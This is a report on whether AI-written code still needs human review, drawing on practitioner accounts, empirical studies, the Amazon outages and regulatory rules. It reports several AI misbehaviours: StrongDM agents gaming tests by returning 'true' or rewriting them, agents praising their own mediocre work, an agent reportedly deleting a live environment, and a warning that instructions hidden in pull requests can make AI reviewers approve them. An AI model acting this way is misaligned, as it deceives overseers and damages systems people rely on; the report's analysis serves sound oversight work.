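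Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes Martin as saying that he skips AI-written code for the same reason he skips the output of a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. He says he has learned to trust a properly constrained AI "within limits". Holkeri objects that a compiler does the same thing every time and that engineers have had decades to verify it. Their inputs also differ. A programming language has exact rules that determine whether the compiler translated the code correctly, but a request to "let customers reset their passwords" leaves the agent to fill in most of the details. Martin's constraints are meant to supply some of that missing precision, so the comparison depends on how well they do so.

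Arrange Act Assert describes a checker that compares the code with a file listing which parts of a program may depend on which others. The agents have to fix any violation before they finish. Goldsmith (2026), in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, reports that Martin sees agents do small tasks ten to twenty times faster than he could, but puts his overall gain at about fivefold because the checks take time. Martin also has an agent audit each finished task, and he advises people to read the audit very carefully, especially the part about what the agent did not do.

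By mid-September, Martin had backed away from the constraints. In a post that Fowler quotes, he wrote that the agents had improved so much while he was building his harness (the rules, tools and checks around them) that he no longer needed it. He suggested that nobody may need more than a very loose one. He did not go back to reading code. But in July he had trusted unread code because of the constraints, and without them other engineers have only his impression that the agents are now good enough. Fowler found Martin's posts on the subject frustratingly short of detail.

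The French developer Frédéric Bouchery has also stopped reading his agents' code. Unlike Martin, who throws specifications away and keeps his rules and thresholds, Bouchery relies on an up-to-date specification so that an agent can change a program safely months later (*I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, 2026). He still makes his agents keep the code readable in case someone has to read it one day.

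### What OpenAI and StrongDM report

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI began building a product without writing any of the code themselves. Five months later, Codex, the company's coding agent, had produced about a million lines, including tests and documentation, in roughly 1,500 pull requests. People may review the pull requests but don't have to, and agents do almost all the reviewing. Lopopolo (2026) estimates in *Harness engineering* that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

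The team stopped reading the code because there was too much of it. The million lines came in 1,500 pull requests, or about 670 lines each. The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, so each engineer would have had to read about 2,300 lines a day. Jain warns that reviewers find far fewer defects when they read faster than a few hundred lines an hour. At 300 lines an hour, the reading would have taken each engineer nearly eight hours a day.

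The engineers put their effort into the harness. Codex can start the application, reproduce a bug and fix it, recording videos of both the bug and the fix. The agents copied bad patterns that were already in the code, and at first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up after them. Later they wrote down rules for good code and had agents look for violations in the background. Few checks can block a merge, because at the agents' speed "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

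That is easier to accept for this product than for most, because it was an internal test version with hundreds of users at OpenAI and some outside testers. Lopopolo says it breaks and gets fixed, but doesn't say how often, and gives no figures for security holes or repair time. Nobody built the same product by hand for comparison, so the tenfold saving is the team's own guess. Lopopolo also says the team doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over years, and warns against assuming that other projects could do the same without a similar investment.

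StrongDM bans human review of code, even for riskier software. Its team demonstrated a program that managed users' permissions across several connected services. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) calls security software the last thing one would expect people to build with unreviewed AI code.

The team soon found that agents cheated on tests. An agent might pass a narrow test with useless code that just returned "true", or rewrite a test to match faulty code. McCarthy says the team switched to scenarios, which follow a user through a whole task, and often stored them outside the code base. An AI model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. Agents built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive so that the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour.

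Hiding the scenarios makes cheating harder, but a satisfaction score doesn't distinguish minor failures from serious ones. If 99 percent of 10,000 runs satisfy the user, the other 100 may misplace a button or give a stranger access to the payroll. Software could also pass every scenario and still fail where a real service behaves differently from its imitation, because agents, as Willison understood it, built the imitations from the services' public documentation. The team reduced this risk by requiring the imitations to work with popular software written for the real services. McCarthy's account includes no satisfaction score, no count of faults in live use and no results from outside security testers. McCarthy suggests budgeting at least $1,000 per engineer per day for AI use, and Willison writes that the method would interest him far less at about $20,000 a month.

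### What the substitute checks can establish

Jain used a password reset to illustrate how a team can write acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished code must meet, before an agent starts work. AI Engineer Programming, in *Why Still Review AI-Generated Code When It Outpaces Human Review?*, reproduces his four criteria. They concern the token, a secret code in the link that the site emails to the user:

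- The token expires after 24 hours.
- An expired token produces an error message that tells the user what to do.
- Each token works only once.
- More than three requests for the same email address within five minutes trigger a limit.

Written criteria let people argue about what the software should do while it is still easy to change their minds. In a trial at Aviator, a team spent two days writing and reviewing a specification, and an agent then wrote about 6,000 lines of code from it. A second agent took six minutes to check the code against 65 criteria and found that it met 60, failed four and partly met one. At 300 lines an hour, a person would have needed 20 hours to read the code. The trial shows that agents can check a long list quickly and find failures. Jain doesn't report whether anyone confirmed that the code met the 60 criteria or looked for faults that the list didn't cover.

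Automated tests turn criteria into examples. One test might create a token, move the clock forward 25 hours and confirm that the site rejects it. The team can rerun the tests after every change with almost no effort, but the tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. The computer scientist John Regehr, quoted in *Do you know how it should work?*, considers even large numbers of test cases weak. Seemann says the most common mistake in writing tests first is leaving out a test.

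Mutation testing measures how well tests catch mistakes. A tool makes small deliberate errors in the code, for instance by changing 24 hours to 48 or deleting the line that cancels a used token, and runs the tests after each one. If the tests still pass, they would probably miss a real mistake of that kind. Tests that catch 180 of 200 errors score 90 percent. *The AI-Ready Software Developer #22* explains why this score is more informative than the usual coverage figure, which counts the lines of code that run during testing even if no test checks what they do. But the tool can only alter code that exists, so it can't reveal that a programmer left something out.

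A formal proof can establish more than any number of examples. Engineers state a property mathematically, such as "no token is ever accepted twice", and a program checks a proof that the code has this property for every possible input and order of events. The result holds only under the stated assumptions, for example that the database saves changes as its makers promise, and somebody still has to choose which properties to prove.

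### A password reset that passes every test

Code can pass sensible tests of Jain's criteria and still be unsafe. This table lists faults that the security guidance in OWASP's *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet* and *Recovery and operations* describes or implies.

| Criterion | A test that passes | A fault that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Each token works only once | Use a token twice in a row: the site refuses the second attempt | Two attempts at the same instant both succeed |
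| A token expires after 24 hours | Try a token after 25 hours: the site refuses it | The database stores tokens in readable form, so a thief with a copy can use the current ones |
| More than three requests for one address trigger a limit | Send four requests for one address: the site blocks the fourth | An attacker sends one request for each of 10,000 addresses |

In the first row, the code fails the criterion, and a better test or a formal proof would reveal the failure. In the other two rows, the code meets the criterion, but the criterion is too weak. The 24-hour limit is generous, since *Recovery and operations* recommends 15 to 60 minutes.

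Suppose an intruder has a customer's password and is logged in to her account. The customer notices something odd and resets the password. Her token works once and within the time limit, and all the tests pass. But the intruder stays logged in, because none of the four criteria requires a reset to end existing sessions. OWASP advises sites to end them automatically or ask the user whether to end them. Mutation testing can't expose the omission, because it alters existing code and the code to end sessions was never written. A proof that the code meets all four criteria would still succeed.

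A reader of Jain's essay on Latent Space pointed out this gap, along with others such as suspended accounts, and argued for better tools for human reviewers instead. Examining the source does give fuller coverage than testing a site from outside, which may reveal some token faults, according to PentesterLab's *Password Reset Code Review and Pentest Checklist*. But a human reviewer new to the subject could read every line and see nothing wrong, while an engineer who had built password resets before, or an AI reviewer with OWASP's guidance, might well ask what happens to existing sessions. The example therefore supports having someone with security experience question the requirements more than it supports having a person read all the code.

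### When the same model writes the code, the tests and the review

In the password reset example too, an author and a reviewer built on the same model could share a misreading. If both take "expires after 24 hours" to mean 24 hours after the user last opened the link, rather than after the site sent it, every check passes, and anyone who keeps opening the link can keep the token valid. Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, calls automated testing problematic when agents write both the code and the tests, and several commenters on Jain's essay raised the same objection.

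Supporters of removing human review respond by separating the agent that writes the code from the agent that checks it. Holkeri recommends that the coding agent not know what the checking agent will look for, and that the checking agent be unable to change the code. He cites Anthropic engineers who found that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is mediocre. Writing the tests before the code also prevents an agent from fitting a test to whatever it has built. Bouchery has his agent turn its tests into an ordinary script, so that no AI model decides whether the code passed. These measures deal with cheating and self-praise, but if the original test contains a misunderstanding, the script will repeat it.

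A model can catch some errors by reviewing its own code afresh. Martin found that his auditing agent often identifies things to fix, and that the work almost always passes a second audit. Passing could mean that the code is now sound, or that the model can't detect the faults that remain.

Monperrus suggests using several models and requiring them to agree, with specialised ones for security. If five reviewers each missed 30 of every 100 errors and their misses were unrelated, about one error in 400 would get past all five. But if 10 of those 30 misses came from a misunderstanding that all five share, at least 10 of every 100 errors would get through, however many reviewers the team added. Monperrus lists how much different models' misses overlap as an open research question. He also warns that an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request telling an AI reviewer to approve it, and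 that no complete defence exists.

Goldsmith would therefore treat AI reviewers as advisers and let only checks that give the same answer every time, such as tests and mutation scores, replace human reading. Anthropic's Claude Code team goes further and lets its AI reviewer approve some changes on its own. Three of its members, in a passage Willison quotes, write that whether a human read the code is "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

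The better answer to the objection is to use information that did not come from the model. A person can write the criteria, or at least read the agent's tests and notice the odd definition of 24 hours, which takes far less time than reading the code. A team replacing an old program can compare the new program's output with the old one's. Neither method covers a case that nobody thought to include.

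### Gradual release and automatic rollback

The last substitute is a staged rollout like Rootly's, with monitoring software that restores the old version if errors or complaints pass a set level. This can reveal faults no one predicted, but it is much worse at finding rare ones. If the first users make 200 password resets a day and a fault affects one reset in 10,000, the chance of seeing it on the first day is about 2 percent.

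Monitoring also catches only the problems it measures. An intruder who stays logged in after a reset produces no error message, and the customer may believe she has locked him out. A rollback cannot recall an email, undo a payment to a thief or restore a customer's privacy. Goldsmith would require that a person or a check be able to block payments, deletions and other irreversible actions. The reset page is harder to classify because its code is easy to roll back, but restoring the old version would not log the intruder out.

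## How often does AI-written code fail, and what do human reviewers add?

Researchers study AI-written code mainly through public projects on GitHub, where they can see who opened a pull request, who commented on it and whether anyone later undid the change. Companies seldom publish such records for their private code. Even the public records are incomplete, because a reviewer who reads a change and merges it without comment leaves no sign of having read it.

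### How much agent-written code people review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub projects. The records show human reviewers on only 15.9 percent of them. The rest had no recorded review or were reviewed only by AI. For some projects, the researchers could also compare agents' pull requests with people's.

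| Pull requests | No recorded review | Review by AI only | A person took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects (33,596) | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| By agents, projects in the comparison (9,616) | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| By people, projects in the comparison (5,574) | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

In projects where the comparison was possible, people helped review about 30 percent of pull requests, whether written by an agent or a person. In the remaining projects, about 90 percent of agents' pull requests had no recorded human involvement. Some of those projects may belong to a single developer with no colleague to review the code, but the study doesn't test this.

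The 84 percent may overstate how much code nobody looked at. Duma and colleagues count a silent approval as no review, because they can't distinguish it from neglect. They also include pull requests that nobody merged, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the code in use went unreviewed. But they count a person who types only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as having taken part. In the comparison projects, about 26 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2 percent on people's pull requests.

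The figure also covers only pull requests from before August 2025. Agarwal and colleagues found that human review of agents' merged changes became much more common after that.

Agents have also begun to review each other's code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found AI reviews on 8.8 percent of 2.83 million agent-written pull requests. The number rose from about 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third. In about five out of six cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. This makes the reviewer more likely to repeat the writer's mistakes, although one product can run several models. The counts are minimums because the researchers included only reviews with a recognisable AI signature. They didn't record whether a person also reviewed the changes.

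### Defects in code that projects accepted

One sign that a change went wrong is that the project later reverts, or undoes, it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed changes merged between December 2024 and July 2025 for 90 days each. Projects reverted 11.5 percent of people's changes, 6.1 percent of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 percent of those by the agent Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Kraishan identified reverts from the wording of later changes to the same file, so some of them may have undone different work.

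In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared how often bugs were introduced by 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and 2,275 from people, drawn from the same Python projects and periods. They searched each project's history for changes whose descriptions contained words such as "bug" or "fix", then traced the corrected lines back to the change that had introduced them. This method misses any bug that nobody has found and fixed. Agents' pull requests introduced bugs slightly less often than people's. The researchers divided each project's use of agents into four periods, and the difference was statistically significant only in the last, where it was still negligible in size.

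Neither study suggests that the agents' accepted changes break more often overall than human changes do. But the agents probably had easier work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues matched pull requests by project and period but not by task, and they found that developers mainly gave agents repetitive, well-defined jobs such as documentation, tests and updates to the outside components that a program relies on.

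These comparisons also cover only changes that projects had merged. If reviewers reject the worst of the agents' work, the rest can look as sound as people's work. A team therefore can't use these figures to predict what would happen if it stopped reviewing.

### Code that passes its tests but not its reviewers

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers, people who help run open-source projects, review 296 AI-written fixes to their projects without knowing who or what had written them. The fixes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real problems from open-source projects and are graded by automated tests. METR concluded that the maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the fixes that had passed the tests.

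This estimate adjusts for how strictly the maintainers judged human work. METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68 percent. METR would therefore score an agent at 50 percent if the maintainers accepted 34 percent of its fixes.

Some of the rejected AI fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which makes a program harder to maintain but doesn't necessarily cause faults for its users. Passing the tests was weaker evidence that a fix was usable than the benchmark scores suggested, but the rejections don't mean that 50 percent of the fixes had bugs.

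METR warns against treating the result as a fair comparison of AI and human programmers. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models are much more capable.

The maintainers also refused nearly a third of the human-written fixes that their own projects had once accepted. On average, they rated the human fixes as 90 percent of the way to being ready to merge, so many of the refusals were probably requests for small changes. Even so, reviewers may block acceptable work far more often than the 2 percent in the earlier invented example.

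### Security flaws

Comparisons of security in AI and human code give conflicting results. Kraishan searched the lines added by each pull request for warning signs, such as a password written directly into the code. These signs don't prove that an attacker could exploit the code. At least one appeared in 2.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5 percent, but its pull requests were about eight times as long as those of the other groups, so there were more lines in which a warning sign could appear.

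*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares human-written functions, which are small units of a program, from public projects with versions that AI models wrote from the functions' descriptions. Across 787,562 pairs checked with the same scanning tools, the AI versions had more security warnings, and more severe ones, in Python and Java. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, the AI versions had fewer severe memory-safety warnings than the human ones.

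Part of the disagreement may arise because the models in this comparison were older and worked from a description of one function, whereas Kraishan's agents could explore a whole project. Improta and colleagues later tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a set they had chosen because it tended to produce problems. The scanners raised security warnings on about a third of the tasks. Ordinary tasks would probably produce fewer warnings.

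An agent with access to the whole project may also copy its existing flaws. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed code from real C and C++ projects at places where a memory flaw had once existed, and asked agents to write the missing part. Each task had one version in which similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly safe, and another in which it was mostly unsafe. The researchers then ran the finished program on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

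OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced working and secure code in 91 percent of attempts when the nearby code was safe, but in only 42 percent when it was unsafe. In one task, it checked that incoming data would fit in the available memory when a neighbouring file contained such a check, and left the check out when the file did not. All five agents in the experiment, including those running the more recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse with unsafe code nearby, by 35 percentage points on average. Telling the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it.

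The experiment used only 20 pairs of tasks, and the researchers picked places where a serious flaw was possible and similar code was available to copy. The 42 percent therefore doesn't tell us how secure agents' code usually is. In a second experiment, where agents wrote self-contained web applications, adding insecure applications to the same project lowered the success rate by only 3.4 points on average. No human programmers did either set of tasks, so we can't tell from the study whether agents copy flaws more readily than people do.

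Sun and colleagues also asked the agents to review the flawed code they had just written, and on average the agents identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. This supports having a model audit its own work, although the test included no sound code and so didn't measure false alarms. A human reviewer might catch some of the flaws the agents missed, but one who mainly checks whether new code follows the project's habits could approve a copied flaw because it matches the existing code. Repairing the old code would help both human and AI reviewers.

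### What changes when a person reviews

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 agent-written pull requests that had received review comments. Their main comparison included only pull requests with comments but no formal decision from a reviewer. Projects merged 68.4 percent of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed and 45.2 percent of the 281 that only AI had reviewed. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist human reviewers, not replace them.

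The gap doesn't show that human review made the code better. The AI reviewers in the data commented on changes but never approved or rejected them. A pull request that interested no maintainer could end up in the AI-only group and stay unmerged however good it was. About 20 percent of the AI-only group was still open, twice the share in the human-only group. The sample also left out every pull request without comments, including any in which an AI reviewer had found nothing to criticise. A high merge rate isn't always a good sign either, since a careful reviewer should keep bad changes out.

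Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that unhelpful AI comments led people to abandon pull requests. They examined the 98 AI-only pull requests that projects had closed without merging, and in 59 of them no more than 30 percent of the comments raised a serious issue. They didn't do the same count for the 127 that projects had merged, so it isn't clear whether unhelpful comments were more common among the unmerged ones.

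Developers act on human advice more often than on AI advice. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), Zhong, Noei and colleagues studied 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 projects. Projects adopted 56.5 percent of the code suggestions that came from people and 16.6 percent of those from AI. The adopted AI suggestions tended to make the code longer and more complicated. These rates suggest that much AI feedback takes time to read without changing anything, but they don't measure how often each kind of reviewer was right, because developers can ignore good advice.

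People also exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. They may have examined the AI-written code more closely, or it may have needed more explaining and correcting. The conversations date from 2022 to November 2025, and AI reviewers have had a year to improve since then.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI code. In a survey of 239 software practitioners reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 43.9 percent said they would block a change by an AI if doubts remained at the end of a review, compared with 19.4 percent for a change by a person. Reviewers may not be stricter in practice. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers judged code labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect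 changes when the code was more complex.

Replacing a human reviewer with more agents may create another problem, since Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents working in teams checked less than a single agent and more often ignored or deflected problems. Having the agents criticise each other's work didn't reliably help, but naming a safety lead did. The study compared teams with a single agent, not with a human reviewer, so it doesn't show how much a person would have caught.

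### Knowledge that teams share through review

The programmer Kent Beck lists sharing knowledge first among the traditional arguments for code review, ahead of catching bugs. He adds that they all assume several people working at a pace that makes review feasible. Zhong and colleagues' data fit the idea that people use review for more than finding faults. More than 95 percent of the AI reviewers' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also asked why the author had done something, discussed tests and explained the project's conventions.

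Some of that teaching loses its purpose when no person wrote the code. Explaining a project's conventions to a new colleague can help them for years, but an agent may need the same instruction the next day unless someone writes it down. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a second paper from Rahman and colleagues' survey, reports that some reviewers said they mentor contributors differently when they can't see a person taking responsibility for the work. A contributor can now produce a change with little effort and leave the reviewer to work out its purpose and test it.

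When human review becomes optional, developers can lose a way to learn about the system. *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, from the software consultancy Atomic Object, describes a client team that tried making human review optional, so that an AI tool's approval was enough to merge a change. An Atomic Object developer who worked with the team had enjoyed reviewing as a way to learn about unfamiliar parts of the system. The team agreed to keep sharing pull requests, ask for a human reviewer on riskier changes and put more work into automated tests.

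Most of these habits lapsed within weeks as the pressure to deliver grew. Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* reports that the team stopped asking for human reviewers even on the risky changes. The AI reviewer was fairly good at catching bugs and, when the task had a clear description, decent at checking whether the code did what the business wanted. It didn't suggest better designs or point out that someone had already solved the same problem elsewhere. Team members learned less about each other's work. Regular meetings helped a little, until people ran out of things to discuss because they no longer knew what their colleagues were doing.

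This is one developer's account, with no count of bugs before and after the change. The developer later found optional review more manageable on a smaller team whose members worked in one place and trusted each other more. But the trial exposes a weakness in plans like Monperrus's, which keep human review for risky changes and use mentoring to spread knowledge. A busy team that can skip human review may skip it for the changes that need it most. A setting that blocks a risky change until a person approves it would at least prevent the team from forgetting the review.

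### Two disputed failures at Amazon

None of these studies counts production failures, such as outages or lost data, so they can't show whether AI-written code causes more of them than human-written code. The evidence on that question comes from individual incidents, and the companies involved may dispute the cause.

In March 2026, Amazon's main shopping site had a six-hour outage that stopped customers from completing purchases or seeing their account details. TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* reported that a faulty code deployment caused it. On 10 March, Amazon held a mandatory meeting about several recent outages, according to Rogelberg (2026), who cites the Financial Times. A briefing for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, and linked them to AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) reported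 that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the briefing and that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

The Decoder reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Amazon already had ordinary code review, but a separate rule for AI-assisted work was new. TechRadar's headline suggests that even senior engineers would need sign-off on their code, so the reports differ on which engineers the rule covered.

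Amazon gives a different account of the cause, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an agent drew inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and an engineer followed it. In its public response, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting a user's error do more damage than it should have. But bad advice from an agent seems related to AI, even though a person chose to act on it. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the question because it sells an AI coding agent.

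If Amazon's account is right, a rule that people must read AI-written code would not have stopped the wiki incident, because there was no such code to read. A senior engineer who reviewed the plan might have stopped it if they knew the system well enough to see that the advice was out of date. One who checked the plan against the same wiki would probably have approved it. A reviewer could plausibly have caught the cause of the six-hour outage if it was visible in the code, but would have been much less likely to catch it if it appeared only under the load of live traffic. Releasing the change to a small share of customers first could have limited the damage in either case.

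In the other incident, in December 2025, a fault disrupted Cost Explorer, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business use to track their spending. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays the Financial Times's account, in which unnamed employees blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. They said it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, the set-up in which the software ran.

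Amazon rejected this account in what GeekWire called an unusually pointed rebuttal. It said the cause was a misconfigured role (a setting that determines what a user or program may do) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The two accounts are compatible, because an agent may have made a destructive choice and a person's mistake in the settings may have allowed it to carry that choice out.

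Reviewing a pull request would probably not have prevented this, because an agent with enough access can delete something by running a command, without proposing any code for review. A person asked to approve the command could plausibly have stopped it, since deleting a live environment is much easier to notice than a missing memory check. Users can require an agent to ask before it takes certain actions, but some let it act alone, partly to save time (Fortune, 2026). An engineer who receives dozens of harmless requests a day may start approving them by habit, as the Therac-25 operator did when she pressed "P". If the role had been set up correctly, the agent could not have deleted the environment, whether or not anyone was paying attention.

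## Who answers for code that nobody read, and which rules require a reviewer?

Amazon and its employees disagreed about who or what was to blame for the December outage. For its own software, the Pentagon has tried to settle in advance who answers for what AI writes. Under the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, developers and their teams remain "fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of any code they generate or modify with AI. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

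### What the Pentagon leaves to ordinary review

The instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input", so teams must treat it as suspect until they check it. The military services and defence agencies must scale their review to the risk. At a minimum, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. For example, a person must approve an agent's rewrite of the password reset in a supply system.

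If the agent only changes the colours of a chart in that system, the instruction requires only ordinary review, "same or similar" to the review and security testing of manually written code. Before the code is merged, it must be checked for problems including security holes, logical errors, subtle bugs and copyright issues. This part does not specify a human reviewer, so an AI reviewer could apparently approve the new colours if the unit's normal process would also let it approve a person's work.

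Much depends on which changes count as critical. Suppose an agent edits a shared function that calculates dates, and the password page uses that function to decide whether a token has expired. The edit looks routine, but a mistake could leave old tokens valid for years. A unit would miss this risk if it classified changes by the file they touch, but would send the change to a person if it traced which other parts of the program depend on that file.

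The person who approves the code may be the developer who set the agent to work, since the requirement for human approval doesn't call for anyone else. Agarwal and colleagues found that developers in public projects already commonly approve code from agents they set to work themselves.

The instruction exempts research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or operational use. A team whose prototype succeeds may then have to check a lot of unread code at once. For covered software, teams must record which models and versions they used to generate or test it, which should help investigators trace a fault.

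In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) took the wording to suggest that personnel "could be on the hook if things go badly". But the paragraph on accountability contains no penalty and no explanation of how a team would divide blame among its members.

### Rules that separate author from approver

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) already sets rules about who may approve code at businesses that handle payment cards. If people review custom code before release, the reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" and must know secure coding practices, and management must also review and approve the change.

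These conditions apply only to manual reviews. The broader requirement, which Cloudaware reproduces, is that a business review custom software before release "to identify and correct potential coding vulnerabilities". The council's guidance allows manual methods, automated ones or both. An AI reviewer can therefore satisfy the broader requirement, and a company that uses only AI review does not have to follow the rule about a second person.

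PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, requires companies to separate roles between development and live systems so that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed". One purpose is to prevent fraud, because two people would have to collude to hide something. *AI Principles*, later guidance from the PCI Security Standards Council, states that AI systems cannot take on responsibility. Companies should therefore not let them give management-level approval or run the whole process of creating and deploying software without a human. The guidance also states that a single person should ultimately answer for what an AI system does.

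This guidance is only advice, and it allows the responsible person to approve AI patching for each system individually or give blanket approval, depending on the risk. Someone who gives blanket approval accepts a type of change without seeing any particular one.

The concern about fraud also affects what makes an AI reviewer good enough. Suppose a payroll programmer tells a coding agent to divert a few cents of everyone's wages to himself, and he can also edit the reviewing agent's instructions. The review won't stop him, however capable the model is. The fraud is harder if colleagues control the reviewing agent, though he could still try hiding instructions to it in the code, the attack that Monperrus warned about. P-SSCRM's *P.4.1 Security code review*, part of a framework for managing risks in software supply chains, calls manual review by another programmer "essential" for finding planted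 flaws. It treats automated tools as a supplement, so an AI reviewer alone would not satisfy it.

Listed companies in the United States face similar checks on the software behind their accounts. Their auditors follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors. They must look for serious, or "material", weaknesses in the controls that keep financial statements accurate. A company with even one material weakness cannot count its controls as effective. According to *AS 2201*, controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than error.

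According to HelpMeTest's *SOX Compliance Testing Guide*, auditors expect someone other than the developer to review every change to a financial system, and they expect companies to prevent developers from deploying their own code to production. This is a vendor's description of what auditors look for, not the text of the law.

An AI reviewer could probably do some of this work. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) adapts a control framework that COSO, a group of accounting and auditing bodies, published in 2013. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* summarises COSO's advice as fitting human review, approval and separation of duties to the risk of each use. UWCISA (2026), an auditing research centre, says the approaches range from redoing all of the AI's work to checking samples of it, and adds its own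 view that having no review is wrong.

Under that approach, an AI reviewer might approve changes to an invoice's layout while accountants and engineers check a sample. A company that banned human review, as StrongDM does, would have more trouble persuading an auditor to trust the code that calculates its revenue. The auditor would also want to know who can change the AI reviewer's instructions. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* already advises auditors to find out whether a company's access controls cover its AI agents.

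### Aircraft and medical devices

The aviation standard DO-178C grades software by how much harm a failure could do. At level A, where a failure could destroy an aircraft, developers must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them "with independence". For verification, that means someone other than an item's developer must check it. The standard's definition of independence also allows a tool to do an equivalent check, so it doesn't rule out an AI reviewer.

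If developers use the tool to replace a check and nobody verifies its output, they have to qualify it, which means producing evidence that it does its job reliably. That is much harder for a model that may give different answers to the same question than for a program that applies fixed rules. A new version of the model would also need fresh evidence, and AI companies release new versions every few months.

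IEC 62304, the main standard for medical device software, likewise requires more verification where a failure could cause more serious injury. Manufacturers choose their own methods for verifying each unit of software, which could include an AI reviewer. But they usually also follow the quality standard ISO 13485, which requires them to validate the software they use in their quality system, including any AI reviewer. Makers of aircraft and medical devices would need much better evidence about the reviewer's miss rate than software companies have published so far.

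### What an injured customer has to prove

These rules govern how companies work, while liability law determines who pays if someone gets hurt anyway. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software and AI systems as products and makes manufacturers liable even when they are not at fault.

Suppose a flaw in an internet-connected oven lets an intruder switch it on while the owner is asleep, starting a fire that burns her and destroys her kitchen. She has to prove that the oven was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. The oven is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, so whether an engineer read every line of the code doesn't by itself decide if the manufacturer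 is liable.

The lack of review could still help her case. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the record of who or what approved the code. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the oven was defective. The manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect was impossible to discover even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. What its own staff knew doesn't matter, so it can't use this defence just because nobody read the code.

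Courts also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, is one source of such rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties, including "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security, begin on 11 December 2027. The Act doesn't require human reviewers, so a manufacturer could rely on AI if it can show that the reviews are effective. A manufacturer that did no security review would break the rule and make the owner's case easier.

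The directive doesn't cover many of the failures that software companies worry about. It covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so the online shop's customers couldn't use it to recover a double tax charge. Businesses can't claim under it either, so they have to rely on contracts and other national laws.

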